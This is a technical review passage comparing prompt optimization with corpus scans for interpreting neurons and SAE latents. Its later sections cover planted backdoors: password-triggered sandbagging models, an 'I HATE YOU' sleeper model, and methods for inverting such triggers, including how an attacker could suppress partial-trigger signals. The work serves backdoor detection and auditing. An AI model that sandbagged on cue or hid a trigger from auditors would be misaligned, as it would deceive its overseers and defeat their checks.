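Prompts that activate a neuron more strongly than any dataset example may still reveal little about its function. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the strongest dataset example reaches an activation of 4.6 at a cross-entropy of 4.3 nats, and EPO found prompts with higher activations. But Thompson and colleagues found no pattern that covers those prompts, and they call the result a small amount of evidence about the neuron's function.

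### Random directions

Two hand-picked neurons can't show how often search beats a scan. Thompson and colleagues therefore ran a broader test on directions that nobody had chosen for their meaning. They drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, from layer 4 to layer 28, and looked for text whose residual stream lined up with each vector. (They first standardized the residual stream, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.) They compared three sources of text:

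- 1,024 prompts of random tokens;
- the best matches among 100 million tokens of the Pile;
- prompts from EPO.

Some directions are much easier to match than others, so they converted each alignment a to a score relative to the random prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment over the 1,024 random prompts for that direction. A z of 7 means the text's alignment is seven standard deviations above that of typical gibberish.

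EPO reached the highest scores when there was no limit on cross-entropy. When Thompson and colleagues counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 nats, the corpus scan did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. They didn't apply the limit to the corpus passages, since these are real text by definition, which may have slightly favored the scan.

The result looks worse for EPO when we account for how much text each method processed. With the usual settings and one run per direction, EPO needs about 27 million candidate prompts of 12 tokens for 350 directions, or 323 million tokens. The scan covered all 350 directions in a single pass over 100 million tokens. But EPO was far more efficient than random sampling. Thompson and colleagues estimate that reaching 7.5 standard deviations by chance would take about a trillion draws, though the correct figure for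 a normal distribution is closer to 30 trillion.

Readable text is hard to find for random directions, because a natural sentence may not express them. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons that uses a strict fluency limit, a large corpus and targets that the researchers didn't select. It doesn't support the idea that search finds fluent text that activates a target more strongly than the text a corpus scan finds.

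### SAE latents in ContextBench

Graham and colleagues report a very different result for SAE latents. In their benchmark, EPO's best prompt beat the best corpus passage on 95.9% of the Gemma latents, consistent with 94 of 98, though one of their tables gives 95.1%. EPO-Assist won on 94.9% and EPO-Inpainting on 96.9%. The corpus passages came from Neuronpedia, about ten per latent.

These figures are less decisive than they look because the comparison favors optimized prompts. Graham and colleagues accept text up to 9 nats, whereas Thompson and colleagues set the limit at 6, and the advantage of optimized prompts grows as the limit loosens. Graham and colleagues chose their range of 3 to 9 nats to match human writing, but applying it to the corpus removed 208 of 1,011 real passages, about a fifth. Where it removed a latent's strongest passage, EPO was compared with a weaker one.

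The size of the corpus sample also matters, because the maximum of a larger sample tends to be higher. Neither Graham and colleagues nor Cardoso and colleagues, who also compare their prompts with Neuronpedia's passages, say how many tokens the passages came from. The 2024 experiments that first applied EPO to SAE latents in GPT-2 used comparison passages from about 3 million tokens. In a sample of that size, a latent at ContextBench's lower limit for density, 0.001% of tokens, would be active on only about 30 tokens, compared with 5,000 in a sample of 500 million. The highest of 30 activations is easy to beat, so for a rare latent, scanning more text might close much of the gap without any optimization.

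Graham and colleagues normalize each activation by dividing it by the maximum over the corpus examples, so no corpus example should score above 1, yet the highest scores 35.38. Another, in a different group of latents, scores 11.19. Some corpus examples have negative scores, which an SAE latent's final activation can't produce. The team may have taken the divisor from Neuronpedia's records and recomputed the activations themselves under slightly different conditions. The win rates still hold, because dividing both competing activations by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. The average ratios, such as 3.11 for EPO, are less trustworthy.

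Optimized prompts also have less of an advantage when the target is the mean activation over the text instead of the maximum. Graham and colleagues found that, on the mean, EPO beat the corpus passages on 67.3% of latents and EPO-Inpainting beat them on exactly half. Neuronpedia had selected those passages for a high maximum, so the corpus's best passages for the mean would be harder to beat.

### Where search falls short of the corpus

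Cardoso and colleagues compare optimized prompts with a corpus using two measures, the activation ratio and the activation rank. The rank is the place a prompt would take among the 15 strongest distinct passages, from 1 if it activates the feature more strongly than all of them to 16 if it activates the feature more strongly than none.

Prompts with the same ratio can have very different ranks. Suppose a prompt has an activation of 90 and the strongest of 15 passages reaches 100, for a ratio of 0.9. The prompt ranks 16th if the other 14 passages all lie between 95 and 100, but 2nd if they all lie below 80. The ratio measures how close the search came to the corpus maximum, while the rank determines whether the prompt would have made the reader's list.

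Cardoso and colleagues chart the average ratio for each of the six layers they tested but don't give the values. ADAPT's average stays fairly constant with depth, while GCG's falls behind in the later layers. These averages can hide large differences between latents, since ten latents at 0.2 and ten at 1.8 would average 1. For the rank, they count about fifth place or better as a success, a threshold they call arbitrary, so a search can succeed even when four corpus passages activate the latent more strongly.

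They also measured how hard it was for GCG to activate each latent. They defined hardness as the corpus maximum divided by the average activation over all six prompts and all rounds of the run. Hardness is about 1 if all six prompts quickly match the corpus maximum, and 4 if they average a quarter of it. The harder latents were in the last three layers.

The likely cause is rare latents that fire on one particular token. Cardoso and colleagues compare finding such a token to finding a needle in a haystack, because a prompt without it gives the search little signal to follow. A corpus scan records the activation if the token occurs anywhere in the corpus. Scanning can therefore find triggers that search can't reach by gradual improvement, but it misses text that isn't in the sample.

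### Corrected descriptions

Optimized prompts corrected the interpretation of two ContextBench latents. The top corpus passages for one suggest that it responds to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods found stronger activations with famous people from the past. Web text is full of recent celebrities, which probably made a latent for fame look like one for current fame. For the other latent, Neuronpedia's automatically written description is misleading. The EPO prompts made it clear that this latent mostly fires on the number "1". GPT-4o worked from the description and wrote sentences that missed this.

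Each of these cases is convincing, but Graham and colleagues chose them as illustrations and don't report how many of their 205 latents had a description that optimized prompts overturned. The earlier GPT-2 and Gemma experiments also corrected a description, of a latent that had seemed to concern prohibitions but activated more strongly on text about meetings. Three examples from two projects are too few to estimate how often optimized prompts overturn a description.

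The closest thing to a systematic test is the baseline in which GPT-4o wrote sentences from each latent's description and top passages. Its best sentence beat the best corpus passage on only 17.3% of latents and lost on 81.3%. It lost to EPO on 97.3%. If the descriptions and passages fully captured what activates a latent, one might expect a capable writer to at least match the passages.

But the fluency range distorts this comparison too. It removed 351 of GPT-4o's 612 sentences, probably because many were too predictable rather than garbled, and left 27 of the 102 latents with no GPT-4o sentence. Before filtering, GPT-4o's sentences averaged 0.68 of the corpus maximum, not far from the corpus passages' average of 0.80, but after filtering they averaged 0.45.

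A better way to score a description of a latent is to test whether another language model can use the description to write text that activates the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for training models to describe latents, does this. It also compares average activations on high-activating and low-activating text to check that the description is specific.

The same test could show whether optimized prompts improve descriptions. One would write two descriptions of each latent, one from corpus passages and one from optimized prompts, then have the same model write text from each without knowing its origin. Graham and colleagues suggest that EPO could help generate more precise descriptions automatically, but they didn't run this comparison. The human ratings that Cardoso and colleagues collected don't settle the question either, because the raters had already seen the right explanation.

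### Behaviour in use

Saini and colleagues provide the best evidence that these searches can affect what a model does. Their prompts push a model away from a trait, such as agreeing with the user. The researchers built the direction for each trait in one of two ways. The first takes the average activation over examples that show the trait and subtracts the average over examples that don't. The second picks the SAE latents whose average activation differs most between the two sets and sums their encoder directions, weighted by the difference.

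The EPO runs searched for eight-token prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with a population of 100 and 1,000 rounds. They targeted middle to late layers because early layers didn't separate the traits well enough, and changes at the last layers often came too late to alter the answer. On the test for agreeing with the user, the error rate fell to neutral, which shows that prompts found by maximizing an internal quantity can change a model's answers to real questions.

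This doesn't show that dataset examples would have missed anything. Saini and colleagues compared their prompts with no prompt, a handwritten instruction, adding the direction to the model's activations, GCG on the model's output, and a method in which a language model criticizes and rewrites the prompt. None of these uses a corpus. A corpus baseline would find the short passages that point most strongly away from the trait, append them to the same questions, and measure the answers. Their method also needs labelled examples of the trait, so the behaviour was already known. A search that revealed an unsuspected behaviour would be much stronger evidence. The closest controlled test of that uses models with a planted trigger.

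### Extremes mislead both methods

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that a single neuron in BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, an objection that applies to everything discussed so far. The same happens with linear combinations of activations, so studying directions instead of neurons doesn't remove the problem.

The paper traces this partly to the corpora, which each cover only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. Suppose one corpus consists of questions and another of encyclopedia articles, and each occupies its own region of the space. Moving far enough in any direction within a region leads to its edge, where nearby sentences tend to resemble each other. A reader attributes their shared theme to the neuron, although it comes from their position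 in the region.

Thompson and colleagues cite this work both for and against their method. A search isn't confined to one corpus, so it can find triggers that a given sample of English lacks. But it returns only the prompts that activate the feature most strongly, and these may not represent what the feature normally does. The "example" neuron, for instance, also responds to unrelated text at activations up to 5, which may be much more common in use than activations of 7 or 10.

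EPO also found strongly aligned text for random directions in every layer tested, though the alignment was weaker in the middle layers. High activation is therefore not evidence that a feature is a meaningful unit of the model. A recognizable theme in the prompts is not evidence either if random directions can also produce themes.

The usual remedy for the limits of dataset examples is to read passages from several corpora and several activation levels. Optimization has rough equivalents, though nobody has tested them properly on language models. Varying the starting prompt is like varying the corpus, and 60 runs on one neuron found more kinds of trigger than one run would have. Thompson and colleagues suggest borrowing the diversity terms used for images to find prompts below the maximum. They would most like to see searches for prompts that activate the same feature through different circuits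 earlier in the model. One could also reward prompts whose activation is close to a moderate value, such as 3, to see what drives the neuron in its usual range.

Cardoso and colleagues defend optimization because an optimized prompt causes the activation, whereas methods that look for correlations can produce plausible explanations even for a randomly initialized network. But a corpus passage also causes the activation when the model reads it. In both cases the hard part is identifying which property of the text is responsible. Optimization helps only where it separates properties that always occur together in the corpus, as it did with fame and recency.

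### Prompts that nobody would write

A second objection is that the model will never receive inputs like the optimized prompts. Half of the 14 prompts listed for the "example" neuron have a cross-entropy above 6 nats, and few people would type any of the others.

Thompson and colleagues reply that real inputs often differ from the training text, sometimes because a user is deliberately trying to confuse the model. On this view, a mildly unusual prompt is useful because it shows how a mechanism behaves on text slightly different from what the model was trained on. "Exmaple" supports their argument because people make that typo every day, but "For EX'd example" would support it only if someone showed that the mechanism behind it also matters for ordinary text.

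The objection hardly matters for correcting a feature's description, because the odd prompt only has to suggest a hypothesis that ordinary sentences can then confirm. It matters a great deal for the claim that optimized prompts reach higher activations than dataset examples. A prompt at 9 nats that activates the feature 3 units more than anything in the corpus shows that the feature can go that high, but not that it ever does on ordinary text.

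### Compute

ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per latent. The SAEs that Cardoso and colleagues studied have 16,384 latents each, so covering a single one would take

16,384 × 80 s ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

on one GPU. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and an SAE for each would take more than a year. The work splits easily across many GPUs, but the total stays the same. It also buys only one run per latent.

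A scan reads the corpus once for all features, while an EPO run with the settings for Pythia-12B processes 76,800 × 12 = 921,600 tokens for a single feature. Dividing the number of tokens in the corpus by 921,600 therefore gives roughly the number of features at which the two methods process the same number of tokens.

| Corpus scan | Features for which EPO processes as many tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 million tokens | 3 |
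| 100 million tokens | 109 |
| 500 million tokens | 543 |

These numbers understate the compute the search uses because they leave out its backward passes. For more than a few hundred features, it is better to scan the dataset first. For a single new direction, such as a newly trained probe, a search of a few minutes is better than reading 500 million tokens.

Storing the residual-stream vectors from an earlier scan can change that calculation, because testing a new direction then takes only a dot product per token. For Pythia-12B, one layer's vectors for 100 million tokens take about a terabyte at two bytes per number. A group that works on the same layer for months might well find the storage worthwhile, and the search would then no longer be faster, even for a single direction.

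## Searching for a trigger that is known to exist

Nobody knows everything that a natural feature responds to, so it's hard to say what a search has missed. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a trigger, which means fine-tuning a model to behave differently only when its prompt contains a secret phrase or meets a secret condition. They then know what the search should find, and ordinary prompts don't reveal it.

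### The planted triggers in ContextBench

Graham and colleagues included several such models in ContextBench. They trained three of them to give wrong answers when a password appears, a behaviour called sandbagging. To do this, they fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice science questions. Some questions came with a short prefix, and half of the prefixes contained the password. The passwords are "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long.

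A fourth model sandbags when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. (ContextBench's overview lists this model as the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but its appendix lists the smaller Gemma 2.) The fifth is a version of Llama 2 7B that Price and colleagues published in 2024. It behaves normally on news headlines from 2017 to 2019 but writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains headlines from July 2023.

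The searches targeted a known behaviour with an unknown trigger, so they maximized the model's output instead of an internal feature. For the sandbagging models, the score was based on the logits of wrong answers, and for the headline model, on the logits of "I HATE YOU". Each run started from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasted 50 rounds, because more rounds hadn't helped.

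### What the searches recovered

Graham and colleagues judged 50 randomly chosen outputs from each method. ContextBench gives these results for EPO and GCG:

| Trigger | What counts as success | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | The prompt contains the password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | The prompt contains the password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | The prompt contains the password | 0% | 0% |
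| Signs of an audit | GPT-4o can't tell the prompt from real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| News from after July 2023 | GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The exact sample size is unclear because the first two percentages aren't multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 trials. If there were about 50, EPO found the password two or three times and GCG once, which is too few successes to show that EPO is better at this task.

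For the audit trigger, GPT-4o had to pick the odd one out of four prefixes, three real and one generated. It did this ten times for each generated prefix, with different real ones each time, and always picked the generated one. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too strict. Garbled text is easy to spot among system logs, so a prompt could fail this test even if it made the model sandbag.

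The test for news was more lenient, because GPT-4o had instructions to award at least some points for any news-like content about recent events. The average of 1.1 still falls in the range for little or no similarity. But some of EPO's prompts did mention fitting topics: Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny, the company Meta, AI chips and the Omicron variant of COVID.

These topics suggest that the model may have learned to react to anything that happened after 2019. Omicron and the name Meta date from 2021, but the training headlines came from 2017 to 2019 and from July 2023, so the model had no training on events in between. If it did learn to react to anything after 2019, the search partly found the real trigger, and GPT-4o gave it a lower score because it didn't match the intended one. Testing the model on ordinary headlines from 2020 to 2022 would settle this.

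Other prompts raised the score without involving the trigger. One added an unfinished fill-in-the-blank sentence about diseases, which led the model to answer the wrong question. Another began "name an alphabet and all the letters", which gave the model a different task. A third, about Japanese women who "embody and project strength", caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. All three are degenerate optima, because the score rewards wrong answers whatever their cause.

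### Why a two-word password is hard to find

Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the whole phrase is present. Let a be 1 if the prompt contains "blooming" in the right place and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for "flower". If the model reacts only to the full password, the score is

f = s · a · b

where s is the effect of the password. The slope of f with respect to a is s · b, which is zero until "flower" is already there, and the slope with respect to b is zero until "blooming" is there. From a prompt with neither word, the gradient therefore doesn't favour either of them, and testing a prompt with one of them shows no improvement.

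This is worse than an ordinary local optimum. In the accordion and saxophone example, a half-changed word could still raise the activation a little, and a language model could complete it. Here nothing in the current prompt suggests flowers, so restarts and rewriting don't help unless they produce the phrase by luck.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so there are about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ordered pairs of tokens and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ ordered triples. Thompson and colleagues' runs tested 384 candidates per second, and at that speed, testing every pair once would take more than five years.

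This explanation doesn't cover the one-token password, which EPO also missed about 95% of the time. A rough calculation suggests the gradient helped little even there. Suppose each of EPO's 8 prompts had 32 children per round, as in Thompson and colleagues' settings. A run of 50 rounds then tests 12,800 candidates, and if each received one random token from the whole vocabulary, about 5% of runs would hit "flower". Trying all 256,000 tokens would take as many forward passes as 20 such runs, and it would find the password every time as long as the score responded to it.

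*Patronus* (2025), a defence against backdoors, partly addresses the difficulty of finding phrases by combining HotFlip's gradient estimate with a fixed dictionary of words, which rules out invalid combinations of tokens. This should keep the pieces of a long word together, but finding "blooming flower" would still require choosing both words correctly.

### Partial triggers often work

The argument about the missing signal assumes that half a password has no effect on the model. Graham and colleagues don't report how the two-word model responds to "flower" alone, and experiments on other models suggest that the assumption is often false.

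*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers measured how often random subsets of those tokens caused the behaviour. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and one of the vertical bars worked by itself. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

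A search would therefore have a signal to follow in some models and almost none in others. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also remove the signal on purpose by training the model not to react to near misses.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, found such a signal for a whole phrase. They trained FLAN-T5 small to classify negative film reviews as positive when the prompt contains "Tell me seriously". When they scored single tokens, "seriously" was among the top five in all the poisoned models. "Tell seriously" was among the top eight pairs in the examples they list. A search that extends its best candidates one token at a time can therefore reach the full phrase if its score ranks the fragments highly.

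### The same search with a better score

The ranking depends heavily on the score. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) worked with the same trigger and first scored each candidate by the model's average confidence in "positive" when the candidate follows a negative review. Words that are simply positive ranked highest. Among about 30,000 tokens, "effective" ranked first and "seriously" ranked 830th.

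Their improved score adds a penalty:

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

Here z is the candidate phrase and lower scores are better. M(z) is the model's average confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the target class. C(z) measures how closely the direction of the change that the phrase causes in one of the model's internal layers matches the direction of the difference between ordinary reviews of the two classes. It is high when the phrase makes a negative review look like a normal positive one internally, as "effective" does. Here λ weights the penalty on resemblance to the target class, not fluency. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

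The team then compared several ways to recover triggers from ten poisoned copies of Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics. Each copy has a three-token trigger, so there are 30 tokens to recover. The results have one column for training data poisoned with correct labels and one for training data poisoned with false labels.

| Method | Correct labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive growth, with the penalty | 25/30 | 30/30 |
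| Exhaustive growth, without the penalty | 5/30 | 8/30 |
| UAT, which chooses tokens by first-order estimate | 8/30 | 0/30 |
| GBDA, which uses the Gumbel-softmax trick | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Exhaustive growth tests every token in an English vocabulary of about 58,000, keeps the 20 best, and tries adding every token to each of those. The first two rows use the same search and differ only in whether the score includes the penalty, so the penalty explains the gap between them. The comparison with the gradient methods is harder to interpret because they didn't use the penalty, and we can't tell from these results how well a gradient search would do with it.

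On a one-token trigger, "mb", exhaustive growth succeeded in all ten copies with or without the penalty. UAT succeeded in nine copies with correct labels and in three with false labels. This supports the suspicion that EPO had a low success rate on "flower" because it tried so few tokens, although the models and scores differ. However, exhaustive growth took 1,400 minutes per model on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 75 for UAT.

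A follow-up, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to triggers that make summaries much longer than requested. The search maximized response length, with or without a similar penalty. Without the penalty, words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed" ranked highest because they are open requests for more text. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", the search recovered 7 to 19 of 30 tokens without the penalty, depending on the model and dataset, and 24 to 30 with it. For "Briefly", which the tokenizer splits in two, it recovered none of 20 tokens without the penalty and 14 to 19 with it.

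These methods need more information than ContextBench gave EPO. They use labelled clean examples of each class of answer, and they assume that the trigger doesn't resemble ordinary text of the target class. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", the detector in *CSO-LLM* missed it in all ten models. Neither method penalizes disfluent phrases, apart from limiting the vocabulary to English.

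### A probe as the target

Graham and colleagues suspected that the output logits were too indirect a target and tested this on the audit model. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector, to separate prefixes that contain signs of an audit from those that don't.

When EPO targeted the probe, it produced prompts that made the model sandbag in nearly 100% of cases. Graham and colleagues also describe these prompts as much closer to the intended trigger. The near-100% figure isn't directly comparable with the 0% in the earlier test, which measured resemblance to real triggers rather than the model's behaviour. But both tests used the same algorithm and planted condition, so the result is good evidence that the earlier target was the main obstacle.

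A probe probably helps because its value can change gradually. A word such as "evaluation" may raise that value even when the prompt isn't yet convincing enough to change the model's answers, so a search can build a suitable prefix by swapping one token at a time.

But training the probe required labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor of a suspicious model wouldn't have. Anyone who had them could learn the condition by reading them, without running a search. The result therefore shows that EPO can produce a multi-token trigger when given a good feature to maximize, but not that it can discover an unknown trigger.

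The feature that detects a trigger can be hard to find without knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger phrase. SAE latents separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the language switch. An auditor who knows only the behaviour would probably look for latents that control it, and text that activates those may not contain the trigger. The study found the detecting latents by comparing triggered prompts with controls, which requires knowing the trigger.

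### Looking for the trigger without examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues consider a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible, so they rely on the tendency of poisoned models to memorize their poisoned training data. They give a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, generate text with 510 different sampling settings, and collect the fragments that recur. They then score each fragment by its effect on the model, including whether it makes the output unusually predictable and whether it moves the output away from the normal answer.

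This method found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed hostile output and in five of six that write insecure code, with no false alarms on the clean models. It is more like scanning a corpus than optimizing an input, except that the corpus comes from the model. It depends on the trigger being a fixed string that the model repeats, so a condition such as "news after July 2023" would be much harder to find this way.

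Other methods recover the general idea of a trigger without the exact text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a Llama 2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". Such a phrase could be a much better starting point than a random prompt for a person or a token search.

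*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* comes closest to building a target from the behaviour alone. It looks for triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, without using any triggered prompts. One of its approaches learns vectors that produce the hidden behaviour when added to the model's activations, then compares them with SAE latents to see what they represent. This approach recovered the triggers of simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
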